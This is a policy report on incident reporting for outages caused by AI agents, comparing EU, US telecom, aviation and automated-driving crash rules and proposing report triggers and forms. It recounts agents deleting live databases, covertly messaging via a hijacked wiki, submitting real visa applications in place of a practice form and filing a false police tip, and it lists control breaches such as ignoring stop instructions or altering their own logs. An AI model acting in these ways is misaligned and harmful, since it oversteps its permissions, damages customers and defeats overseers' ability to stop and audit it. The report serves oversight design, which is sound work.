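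The office can therefore obtain detail that a company left out of its first report. But it must first know about the incident, which can depend on chance, as a separate case shows. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI then filed a report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard.

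That report may not have been mandatory either. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) finds it hard to fit the wiki into the Act's definition, and suggests why a company might report anyway. The Code of Practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and OpenAI had just said publicly that its disclosure practices needed to expand. Hennis adds that the code requires developers to consider near misses when they reassess risks, although the Act never mentions them. A developer that has signed the code might therefore keep internal records of events it does not report to regulators.

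Both of OpenAI's reports followed incidents that had attracted wide attention or soon would. Companies may be less forthcoming about a deleted database that no one besides their customers has noticed. GovAI adds that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. An outage report under Article 55 could therefore reach the AI Office without helping another cloud provider that runs the same agent.

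### The White House demand and the voluntary US practices

Fischer and Presta point out that no US federal law clearly requires developers to report such incidents. In October 2026, however, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It made this demand after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, told to fill in a practice copy of a government form, had instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website.

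Hoefer reports that the task force then assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, to work out how AI companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The process could apply to outages if "other incidents" includes mistakes by agents at customers' sites. The demand addresses AI developers, so it probably would not apply to a cloud provider that only uses someone else's model. A White House statement also does not create a duty that a court would enforce, although companies that want good relations with the government have reason to comply.

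Immediate disclosure also depends on prompt detection. In another incident, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of that delay came before detection, so a reporting deadline that started at detection would have allowed it.

NIST, the NSA and CISA published more detailed voluntary practices in the same month. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what their agents did and find the root cause. Developers should also strengthen controls before a system resumes work. The agencies define a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one, and they offer channels for reporting both near misses and control incidents.

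These are the only American rules in this group that include near misses. An engineer who stopped an agent just before it deleted a live database would have something to report. The practices would also have helped with the second example outage, because tamper-resistant records of the first outage would still have existed four months later.

However, they do not cover the example, because they concern training and evaluating advanced agents, and the cloud provider was doing neither. They also exclude events caused primarily by an outsider's instruction, such as text planted for the agent to read. CIRCIA, as proposed, would cover those events but probably not an agent's own mistakes, so probably neither set of rules would cover an unprompted mistake in a customer's live system.

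## Deciding whether agents need a reporting duty of their own

The cloud provider in the example probably has no duty to report the outage under existing rules, and the bank's EU report has no field for an agent's involvement. Regulators could fix the bank's form fairly easily by adding a question about agents, but covering the provider's outage would require a new duty to report agent-caused outages that are too small for the existing rules.

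Several of the usual arguments for a new duty turn out to support only the added question.

### The case for a new duty

The most common complaint about existing reports is that they record an outage's effects but miss its cause. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, similarly argues that the incident reports some regulators collect are unlikely to capture the novel harms of frontier AI. Public incident data from ENISA, which covers sectors from energy to banking, supports the complaint for outages. It sorts 1,954 reports for 2025 under seven causes, none of which is AI, and lists the cause of 473 as "unknown". An agent's mistake could be among the 157 reports of a "mistake or omission" or the 145 of faulty "software compatibility/configuration". But regulators can fix this defect by changing the forms, without making more outages reportable.

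Companies also choose how to label their own failures, as Amazon did with Kiro. A new duty could give them more reason to leave agents out. A bank that has to report an outage anyway loses little by mentioning an agent. But if an outage becomes reportable only when the company mentions an agent, the company has a reason to blame a "permissions error" and file nothing, which leaves the regulator with no report to query.

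The argument from shared models is harder to answer by improving the reporting form. Pendleton and colleagues note that a handful of private companies attract most of the investment behind AI, and many operators run agents on those companies' models. If a model tends to delete and rebuild a system when a repair stalls, the same failure could occur at dozens of operators, each of which would see one odd event too small to report.

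All widely used software carries some risk of this kind. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, cite the July 2024 outage involving Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, which disrupted airports worldwide without any AI. But a faulty update usually fails everywhere at once, so people notice it without a reporting law. A flaw in a model's behavior would show up on different days, as different commands, at companies that don't talk to each other. The developer might not notice it either. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that agents' downstream effects can be invisible to the companies that deploy them or supply their computing power.

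So far the evidence for such a shared fault is weak. The agents at PocketOS and in the case Antipov describes both ran versions of Claude Opus, and both deleted a production database that they may have confused with a test system. Two cases with different versions of a popular model could easily be a coincidence.

The best argument for a new duty is that small outages can warn of large ones. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford, argues that many risks of advanced AI depend on context and may become apparent only after deployment, which limits what testing beforehand can achieve. If so, small outages would be a chance to discover those risks with little harm.

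Studying small outages helps prevent large ones only if the two have similar causes, and often they don't. Investigating a cable cut by a digger, for example, teaches little about outages caused by floods. The assumption is more plausible for agents, because the damage depends heavily on which systems the agent has permission to access. The command that wiped PocketOS's database would have been just as easy to issue at a payment company. Adding a question to existing outage reports would not capture small outages caused by agents, because companies don't file reports about them.

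### The case against

Amazon defended Kiro by arguing that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same outage. The company was not discussing legislation, but its argument supports the main objection in principle to a separate reporting duty for agents. If Amazon is right, a law that singles out agents treats equal harms unequally. The law may also become outdated, since the line between an agent and ordinary automation could be hard to draw in five years.

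But regulators already single out particular causes. NIS2 requires companies to say within 24 hours whether they suspect malice, and the United States has separate crash reporting for automated vehicles. A legislator can require outages to be reported regardless of cause and still collect information about causes, so this objection is much stronger against a separate reporting trigger for agents than against a question about agents in existing reports.

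The cause of an outage is also often disputed, as it was with both Kiro and the FAA's network. A duty that applied only after someone proved that an agent caused the outage would start far too late. Legislators could instead ask whether an agent changed the affected system shortly before or during the outage, which good logs can show within hours. This test would also catch harmless agents, such as one that restarted a server while a cooling failure took down the building. As agents take over more routine operations, they will be involved in almost every outage, so a duty based on involvement alone would gradually expand to cover nearly all of them.

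More reports also mean more work. CISA expects companies to spend more on learning its rule than on filing reports under it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* therefore seems too optimistic in arguing that companies bear a cost only when an adverse event occurs and that regulators can ask for less documentation when the event is minor. Companies that already report under NIS2 or DORA would find it much cheaper to answer an extra question in those reports than to comply with an extra law.

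Officials have to read the reports, and a flood of trivial ones could hide the serious ones. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* treats filters against spurious reports as necessary in any reporting system, and also suggests that agents could collect incident information and file reports themselves. This would spare engineers some work during an outage. But Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. An agent could reasonably fill in the times and commands from a protected log, but a person should write the explanation.

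Fear of blame is a more serious problem, because it affects the quality of every report. Agarwal and Nene suggest that companies are especially reluctant to disclose an "AI failure" while AI attracts so much public scrutiny. An operator in that position might end its investigation as soon as it finds a faulty permission. Companies are also unlikely to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and health care, and concludes that systems rarely combine learning and accountability successfully.

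Finally, agents may prevent more outages than they cause. If an agent fixes a hundred faults before customers notice and then causes one outage, the regulator hears only about the outage. No public figures show whether the real ratio is better or worse. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports that there is no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare it over time, so regulators who wanted to measure the ratio would have to work out their own methods. Although a reporting duty would not ban agents, one that applied only to them could push operators back to scripts, which can do the same damage without triggering the duty.

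### What telecom reports have revealed

European telecom operators have reported outages by cause for more than a decade, so their record gives some idea of what an added question could achieve. Under rules that NIS2 has since replaced, operators reported significant incidents to national authorities, which sent ENISA a summary of the largest ones each year. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) analyses 188 of these incidents and measures the damage in user hours, which work like the FCC's user-minutes.

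| Root cause | Incidents in 2024 | Share of incidents | User hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 113 | 60% | 548 million |
| Human error | 35 | 19% | 402 million |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 605 million |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 8% | 184 million |

A duty to report only attacks would have missed 92% of these incidents, which is a good argument for rules based on an incident's effects. The thresholds also kept the number of reports manageable. The average incident caused about 9 million lost user hours, more than 40 times as many as the example outage.

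Operators also reported more detailed technical causes. Faulty software changes and updates did the most damage, at 524 million user hours, or 30% of the total. Of those hours, 341 million were recorded under human error and 183 million under system failure. Because the same kind of event can be recorded under either category, someone who looked only at the main categories would miss the most damaging technical cause of the year, and faulty changes made by agents would be at least as easy to miss.

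The telecom scheme solves this well by flagging third-party failures separately from the root cause. Operators flagged 65 of the incidents this way, and gave the root cause as system failure in 42 of them and human error in 19. DORA's form instead lists "third-party failure" as one of the causes. A flag for agents like the telecom one would let an operator record both the faulty permission and the agent without deciding which was the real cause.

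Such a flag would take years to produce reliable trends. If agents had been involved in 5% of the telecom incidents reported in 2024, ENISA would have received about nine such reports from all of Europe. The total number of user hours lost is even less stable than the number of incidents. In 2021, human error accounted for 90% of all user hours lost. ENISA's *Telecom & Trust Services Incidents in 2021* attributes that share to a single cross-border incident that three countries reported separately. One large agent-caused outage could distort the statistics in the same way.

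Near misses rarely appear in the telecom record. ENISA received one in 2024. Its data for all sectors contains 89 for 2025, under 5% of the reports. Companies can report near misses voluntarily, but few do, and a new question on mandatory forms would not change that.

It is unclear whether this reporting has made telephone networks more reliable, partly because there is no comparable group of operators that did not have to report. The number of incidents reported each year has reached a record high, while the hours lost are back to about the level of ten years ago. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that networks may have become more resilient, but they caution that most countries have lowered their reporting thresholds in recent years, which would add smaller incidents to the count even if the networks had not changed.

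### Aviation's two channels

Aviation deals with the fear of blame by separating mandatory from voluntary reporting. In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and others to report certain safety events within 72 hours, and requires airlines and authorities to run voluntary channels for everything else. Employers generally may not punish staff for what they report, except for wilful misconduct and gross recklessness. In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to penalise them.

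The FAA, the American regulator, also runs eight voluntary programmes of its own for different groups, including flight attendants, technicians and dispatchers. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's database under a largely voluntary system. Air traffic service employees supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had already filed.

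That figure is probably the most encouraging in the literature on voluntary reporting, but bird strikes are easier to get reported than outages caused by agents. A bird strike leaves a mark on the aircraft and nobody blames the pilot, whereas an agent-caused outage may leave evidence only in the operator's logs and embarrasses the people who granted the agent its permissions.

The benefit of having several sources carries over better. An authority that received even short notes from a bank, its cloud provider and an AI developer could match them by date and service, provided they used common definitions. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, attributes fragmented and inconsistent reporting in health care to the lack of a common framework. It also recommends a safety board to investigate significant AI incidents, as similar boards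 do for air crashes. Such a board could have obtained the internal report that would help to settle the Kiro dispute.

Aviation's legal protections are harder to copy because they mostly protect individuals, who might otherwise lose a licence or a job. The reporter of an outage is usually a company, which worries mainly about lawsuits and losing customers. Giving the company immunity would remove much of the accountability that reporting is supposed to create, and customers who had lost data would reasonably object.

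Protection for individual engineers would be easier to justify. With a confidential channel to a regulator, the employees who described the Kiro outage to a newspaper would have had a less drastic option. The channel would also help engineers report near misses that they consider important but a manager may prefer to ignore. Wei and Heim suggest running separate systems when one cannot serve both goals. For agents, the mandatory form could include a flag for counting and accountability, and a body that cannot impose fines could run a protected channel for candid explanations.

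### Whether reporting changes behaviour

Laws that require companies to disclose data breaches offer a more direct test of whether reporting reduces harm. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states that adopted such laws at different times between 2002 and 2009. It estimated that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average.

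The breach study found a real but modest effect, and disclosure may not work the same way for outages caused by agents. Breach laws require companies to tell victims, who can then cancel a card or watch their accounts, and the publicity gives companies a reason to improve their security. A confidential report to a regulator does neither, so it reduces harm only if the regulator acts on it by warning other operators or demanding changes. The study therefore supports telling customers about agent-caused outages at least as much as telling the authorities.

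The study also measured harm using identity theft complaints, which did not depend on companies' own breach reports. Agent-caused outages have no equivalent measure, so if reports doubled after a new duty began, nobody could tell whether agents were causing more outages or companies were reporting a larger share of them.

### The proposals on the table

Matias and Zhang's proposal comes closest to a reporting duty for agents. Their paper for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University responds to New York's RAISE Act, which covers models based on the money and computing power needed to train them. They argue that these criteria cannot account for agents, and that regulators should instead consider how autonomously a system acts, where a company has deployed it and which tools it can use. They also argue that reporting should extend along the whole supply chain, because anyone can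 download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot observe what happens to it afterwards.

These criteria suit the example well because the agent acts without approval, maintains databases that a bank depends on and can delete live systems. These facts matter more to the outage than the cost of training its model. The criteria identify the agents worth watching, but legislators would still have to decide which of those agents' failures must be reported. Matias and Zhang also want standards for analysing incidents and infrastructure that makes reporting less burdensome. Both would be useful with or without a new duty.

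Agarwal and Nene instead propose extending India's telecom rules to high-risk AI incidents and having an existing body, such as the telecom regulator, collect the reports. India has no general AI law, and its 2024 telecom rules require companies to report an event within six hours only if it puts cyber security at risk. An AI system that reboots equipment at peak hours, or restores service in the wrong order after a storm, might cause hours of disruption without meeting that description. Agarwal and Nene would also accept voluntary reports from suppliers and customers, and protect those who report in good faith.

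Using an established regulator avoids creating another overlapping authority, and the many countries without an AI law could copy the approach. However, the proposed definition is too broad for outages. It includes any event in which an AI system introduces "unpredictable outcomes in automated processes", which could cover an agent's normal operation. Agarwal and Nene also accept that India's older cyber incident rules would already cover a complete network failure caused by AI, so the gap they identify is mainly degraded service. Its size is unknown because data on AI failures in Indian telecoms is scarce. They suggest testing the reporting rules in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with a limited group of companies, which seems a sensible way to find out how large the gap is.

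A purely voluntary scheme would be easier to pass. Robusto (2025), in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks the US Congress to create a voluntary national reporting hub. But existing voluntary collections are not encouraging. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven contributors had submitted more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. An official hub might do better if it promised confidentiality, but the small number of near misses in ENISA's data suggests that having an official body to report to is not enough.

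Pendleton and colleagues' resilience agenda for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, is mostly relevant to timing. They compare the spread of AI through critical infrastructure with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards in place before changing course becomes too costly. This is a fair argument against waiting ten years for perfect statistics, but it doesn't favour creating a new duty over adding a question to an existing form, and regulators can usually change a form faster than a parliament can pass a law.

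The added question would also require the least new design. The sample AI incident form from Sidhu and colleagues already has space for a system's level of autonomy, its connections to outside tools, and whether it was the main cause or one of several. Its list of intended uses includes facial recognition and hiring but not operating computer systems, so an operations agent would have to go under "other".

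### The facts that would decide it

The case for going beyond an added question depends on a few facts that nobody has yet published.

| What regulators need to know | Finding that favours an added question | Finding that favours a new duty |
|---|---|---|
| How many agent-caused outages fall below existing thresholds, and why they happen | Few, or with causes that larger outages also reveal | Many, with causes that could produce a large outage elsewhere |
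| Whether the same failure recurs at different operators | Rarely; most cases trace back to one company's permissions | Often, and operators do not hear about it from the developer |
| How often agents' changes cause outages, compared with similar changes by people and scripts | No more often | Clearly more often, or with worse damage |
| What authorities can do with reports of small outages | Little, because they lack the staff to analyse them | Warn other operators within days |

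Both options depend on companies reporting accurately. Regulators could check this by comparing a sample of reports with the underlying logs. If they found that companies often left out an agent's involvement, companies would evade a new duty in the same way, and better logs and inspections would be more urgent than either reform.

Regulators could collect much of this evidence without new legislation. For example, the EU's financial supervisors could ask the critical IT suppliers they oversee to list every outage involving agents over a year, however small, and to give the number of changes made by agents, by engineers and by scripts. Adding a question about agents to existing outage report forms would not provide these figures by itself, because the forms cover only outages that companies already have to report.

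## Choosing a threshold and a deadline

A new reporting duty needs a deadline and a trigger, which is the fact that makes an outage reportable. The trigger could be the size of the outage's effect, an agent's involvement, an agent's breach of its limits, or repeated outages. Suggested wordings and numbers without a named source are this report's own analysis.

### Size of effect

The EU's test for cloud services is based on the share of users affected, while the US telecom rule multiplies the number of users affected by the length of the outage in minutes. The first example outage falls below the EU's 5% threshold, but its 12.48 million user-minutes (16,000 users × 780 minutes) are about 14 times the US threshold of 900,000.

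A percentage threshold favours large providers, because the same loss is a smaller share of a larger customer base.

| Provider's users in the EU | Users it can lose without meeting the 5% test | Would losing 16,000 users for 13 hours meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5,000 | Yes (16%) |
| 400,000 | 20,000 | No (4%) |
| 10 million | 500,000 | No (0.16%) |
| 50 million | 1 million (the fixed limit) | No (0.03%) |

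An outage at the provider with 10 million users could cut off half a million of them for 13 hours, or 390 million user-minutes, without meeting this test. An outage at a firm with 200 users would meet it if it cut off 11 of them for just over an hour.

A threshold in user-minutes, by contrast, can require large providers to report minor outages. A provider with 50 million users reaches 900,000 user-minutes when one user in 10,000 loses service for three hours, which may happen every week. The telecom threshold is therefore probably too low for the largest cloud companies. The example outage would still be reportable at 5 million user-minutes, but not at 50 million. A regulator could compare thresholds by applying each to a year of providers' past outages and counting the reports.

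The count also depends on who is a user. The bank's outage was over ten hours shorter than the provider's, but it came to 27 million user-minutes (180,000 clients for 150 minutes), more than twice the provider's total. If the provider counts the bank as one customer, its figure will omit most of that harm. A drafter could require a report when an outage exceeds either a user-minute total or a percentage. The percentage test should apply only above a minimum number of users, so that tiny firms do not have to report trivial failures.

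### How the US collects crash reports on automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has used an involvement trigger since 2021, so companies do not have to decide whether automation caused a crash. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report certain crashes if automation was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. The order covers automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises.

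The window matters because automation can switch off just before an impact. In October 2021 a faulty diagnostic check shut down the driving system of a Pony.ai test car in California. Less than two and a half seconds later the car hit a street sign, according to Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022). A rule that covered only crashes in which the automation was on at the moment of impact would have missed this one. The order also counts failed attempts to engage the automation.

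A company must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing after the crash. Before the June 2025 changes, companies had to file the first report on the most serious crashes within one day.

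The 2025 version also added a damage threshold for less serious crashes of automated driving systems, which companies report monthly. They must report such a crash only if they expect the damage to exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports from several companies about the same crash when their information was the same, and monthly reports from companies with no crashes.

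*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) counts 3,773 filings that companies had made on automated driving systems by August 2026. Removing repeat versions, duplicates and crashes outside the study's scope left 2,450 incidents. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that around 110 companies will make about 9,574 filings a year, including filings on Level 2 systems. At about two hours each, these should take 19,208 hours in total, down from 31,319 under the earlier rules.

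### What the crash reports achieved

By 15 May 2022 NHTSA had received reports of 130 crashes involving vehicles with automated driving systems. One report revealed a crash that led to a software recall, probably the Pony.ai crash, after which NHTSA asked the company to recall three vehicles. The agency also says the Level 2 reports informed many investigations.

Mandatory reports can show trends that press coverage misses. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on the press, with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing autonomous vehicles. The press-based data showed only two of the five shifts visible in the mandatory reports.

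However, an involvement trigger ensures only that the regulator hears about an event. A company can still file on time and leave out the most important fact. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, although the company had given the agency a video of the crash before filing. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 and added details to four reports on other crashes.

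Reports can also arrive late. In August 2025 the agency opened an investigation into Tesla reports filed several months or more after the crashes, although the rules required them within one or five days after the company received notice (Shepardson, 2025, *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*).

The most common criticism is that companies do not have to say how many vehicles they run or how far the vehicles travel, so a high crash count may only reflect a large fleet. A manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data may also report more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such reports are useful for monitoring but cannot be used to rank companies by safety without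 further information.

Senators Markey and Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA asking it to collect mileage and fleet sizes, and to require reports of incidents other than crashes, such as automated cars blocking emergency vehicles (Office of Senator Markey (2026)). They also objected that Tesla regularly redacts details of its crashes as confidential, and that Tesla's own safety statistics count a crash only if the automation was on within the five seconds before it. NHTSA had already declined to add mileage, saying the order was an early warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

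Some comparisons don't require mileage. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes make up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. A regulator could similarly check whether deletions, for example, account for a larger share of outages after agents' changes than after engineers' changes. This would not show whether agents or engineers cause more outages per change.

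### An agent's involvement

An involvement trigger might require a report if an AI agent changed the affected system in the 24 hours before an outage or during it. This avoids most of the Kiro dispute. When Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, it denied that they caused the outage but not that they were involved, so it could report the event without conceding anything about the cause.

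The drawback is a large number of irrelevant reports. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) reviewed 1,493 crashes and found that the automated vehicle was standing still in about 60% of those that happened with the automation engaged. In 97% of the rear-end crashes, the other vehicle ran into the automated one. Many of these reports describe a human driver's mistake, though some are still useful because a car that stops in a dangerous place can contribute to a crash.

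This problem would be worse for outages because the window has to be much longer. A driving error usually leads to a crash within seconds, while a bad configuration change may do no harm until traffic peaks the next morning. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 systems, its agents' changes are spread among them at random, and one system fails for an unrelated reason. The table shows the probability that an agent changed that system shortly before it failed.

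| Window before the outage | Agents make 100 changes a day in total | Agents make 1,000 changes a day in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 4% |
| 24 hours | 10% | 63% |
| 7 days | 50% | More than 99% |

At 1,000 changes a day, a 24-hour window would make most unrelated outages look agent-related. These figures also leave out changes made during the repair, which would add many more if agents do most repairs. Even a one-week window would miss a fault that stays dormant for months, like the one Microsoft first blamed for its November outage.

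The $1,000 rule suggests a way to reduce this over-collection. It exempts minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one, but still requires reports of those in which the automated vehicle hit something. If an agent changed the component that failed, a drafter could set a low threshold, such as 30 minutes of lost service for 1,000 users. If the agent only changed something nearby or helped with the repair, the ordinary effect threshold would apply.

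### Exceeding permission or resisting a stop

A trigger could instead depend on what the agent did, even if no customer lost service. The voluntary US guidance on control incidents takes this approach. Such a trigger would cover cases where an agent used a credential nobody had given it for the task, or kept working after an engineer told it to stop.

Such a trigger depends on the limits each operator sets. If an operator lets its agents do anything, they can never exceed their permission and it has nothing to report. A careful operator with strict limits would report more breaches and might look less safe. The law could avoid this by listing the reportable acts itself:

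- using a credential issued for another purpose;
- deleting live data or its backups without separate approval;
- continuing after an instruction to stop, or disabling the means of stopping the agent;
- altering or deleting the log of its own actions.

The list should exclude commands that the system refused, unless the agent then found another way to do the same thing. Agents may run into refusals many times a day in ordinary work, and reporting each one would make the serious cases harder to find.

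### Repetition

The EU's rules on repeated incidents apply only when the incidents share an "apparent root cause", which the operator can describe narrowly enough to avoid a match. A more objective test would be whether agents built on the same model took the same kind of action in both outages. The two example outages would match because an agent deleted a live environment each time, regardless of which permission it used.

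A trigger based on repetition works only after the second failure. It also counts each company's outages separately, so ten operators with one deletion each would report nothing. It can therefore supplement another trigger but not replace it.

### The cases compared

The table assumes that each rule applied to the company concerned, wherever it was based.

| Trigger | Example outage | Kiro | PocketOS |
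|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5% of users for over an hour | Not reported: 4% | Unknown: no public user numbers | Reported, if the deletion cut off most customers, as seems likely |
| 900,000 user-minutes | Reported: 12.48 million | Reported if at least 1,154 users lost service for 13 hours | Reported if at least 500 users lost service for 30 hours |
| An agent changed the system in the previous 24 hours | Reported | Probably reported, even on Amazon's account | Reported |
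| An act on the list of breaches | Reported, unless someone approved the deletion separately | Reported on the employees' account; Amazon's leaves it unclear | Reported |
| The same kind of failure within six months | Reported after the second outage | Unknown: Amazon disputes the alleged earlier event | Not reported: one known event |

The involvement trigger is the clearest to apply because it requires neither user numbers nor a finding about cause. But all three cases were considered for the table because people already associate them with agents. A random sample of cloud outages would show how often the trigger also applies when the agent involved did no harm.

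### When to ask about the agent

Operators seldom know the cause of an outage within 24 hours, but many can find out by then whether an agent changed the system. A reporting rule can therefore require them to disclose an agent's involvement in the first notice and the cause later.

| | Asking in the first notice | Asking only in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Main benefit | The authority can warn others running the same agent within a day or two | The answer rests on a finished investigation |
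| Main cost | Engineers must check the logs during the emergency | Under NIS2's timetable, the warning could come almost five weeks late |
| Likely error | Many answers of "not yet known", and some wrong ones | An agent missing from the account because the operator settled on another cause |

NHTSA accepts incomplete early reports. A company must state what it knows when the report is due, explain any gaps and update important details by the middle of the month after it learns of them. The agency expects 4% of its five-day reports on automated driving systems to need an update, compared with 9% for Level 2 driver-assistance systems, whose makers often have less data. Similarly, an operator whose agents share engineers' accounts is likely to have less data about an outage, and so more reports to update, than one whose agents have their own accounts and logs.

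A drafter could ask for "yes", "no" or "not yet known" at 24 hours, require a firm answer or an explanation at 72 hours, and leave the agent's role in the outage to the final report. In the example, the provider could answer "yes" on the first day. The bank would write "not yet known" and correct this once the provider replied. The Cruise case shows why there should be a penalty for leaving out a known fact, but an honest "not yet known" should carry none.

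The rule must also define when the reporting period starts. Under NHTSA's order, it starts at "notice", which includes unverified information in any form from any internal or external source. For outages, this would probably include an alert that an agent recorded at 3 a.m. and then closed, even if no employee saw it until 9 a.m. NIS2 is less strict because its reporting periods start only after an initial assessment. A fair compromise would start the period at the alert only if the system had already recorded that customers had lost service.

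### Near misses and small firms

NHTSA has refused to require reports of near misses because of the extra work, and the 2025 changes reduced reports of minor collisions, which the agency argues are less likely to provide useful information. That argument is weaker for AI agents, because a deletion that an engineer stops in time can reveal the same fault as one that succeeds.

The preamble to the European Commission's cloud rules already says that companies should monitor their systems to detect near misses and evaluate them. A new rule could require prompt reports for acts on the list of breaches and only a quarterly count of other near misses. A sudden rise in one operator's count would give the authority a reason to ask questions.

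Exempting small firms from reporting outages caused by agents is harder to justify than exempting them from most other rules. PocketOS is a small company, and its outage is the best-documented case of an agent deleting a live database. A blanket exemption would exclude such cases even when they involve models that large operators also use.

The two hours that NHTSA allows for each report include an hour of an engineer's time and 20 minutes of a lawyer's. A small firm could manage that once or twice a year, but it may have no lawyer and would also need time to learn the rule. A one-page form and a week to file it would be reasonable for small firms. The Commission's rules already let very small companies use other safeguards, such as more monitoring and logging, when they have too few staff to separate conflicting duties. Better logs would also make the question about agents easier to answer.

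NHTSA limits the burden by naming the companies that must report, currently 106, and it can add or remove names. This works in an industry with few manufacturers but would work less well for agents, which any company can start using. Matias and Zhang point out that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026.

### How thresholds fail

An operator can stay below a threshold by splitting one incident into several. Suppose the example provider restored service for a few minutes after every 55 minutes of downtime. Each interruption would total 880,000 user-minutes, just below the US telecom threshold, and none would last the hour that the EU test requires. This can also happen innocently when a repair keeps failing. The law should treat interruptions of the same service within 24 hours as one outage unless the operator shows they are unrelated. It should also stop operators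 from counting a service's products or regions separately.

Relabelling is harder to prevent. If only "AI agents" trigger a report, a company can avoid reporting by calling its product "intelligent automation", so the definition has to describe what the software does. Even honest companies use labels differently. Under earlier versions of the US order, companies reported some Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and some automated driving systems as Level 2. Jang found that Waymo entered "none" as the operator of its driverless cars, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search for "none" in the crashes from 2021 to 2024 would have returned 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company.

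An operator's ordinary practices can also distort a threshold. Towing is meant to indicate serious damage, but Jang argues that fleet operators recover any automated car that cannot resume driving by itself. The reports contain 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed towing, and 159 in which the other vehicle did. The same could happen with outages. After an agent's mistake, a cautious provider might shut down a whole service to check for damage, and would then report a larger effect than a provider that kept its service running.

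The opposite problem is that companies over-report to protect themselves. Missing a report under the US order can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, while an unnecessary report takes about two hours of work, so a company in doubt will usually file. Earlier versions of the order also created duplicates by requiring several companies to report the same crash. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) reduced 2,295 reports on automated driving systems to 1,520 incidents.

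Large penalties also do little to make reluctant companies look for reportable outages. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and propose strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest. A drafter could let operators withdraw a good-faith report without penalty if the event turns out not to qualify, and require the regulator to publish examples of outages that companies do not need to report.

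## Writing the report and using it to oversee AI

A reporting rule's trigger and deadline determine which outages an authority is told about. The questions on the form determine what it can learn from a report, and its ability to act on the answers depends on which offices receive them.

### What the report should contain

The report should first identify the agent by naming the product, the model inside it and the exact version of each. Ezell and colleagues explain that investigators need the version to group incidents caused by the same system and to reconstruct what happened. The name of a model family is too vague, because a developer may change a model's behaviour between versions.

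The report should quote the task verbatim, because "clear the storage fault" and "clear the storage fault, rebuilding if necessary" lead to different conclusions about a deletion. If another agent issued the task, the operator should trace the chain of instructions back to whoever started it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* includes this chain among 17 elements for reports on security incidents involving agents.

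The report needs to list separately what the agent was permitted to do and what it did. If an agent never needs to delete anything, the operator can remove that permission with little disruption. The report also needs to list separately what approval the rules required and what approval someone gave. An operator with no approval rule needs to write one, while an operator whose engineer approved a deletion without reading the request needs to improve how its engineers review requests.

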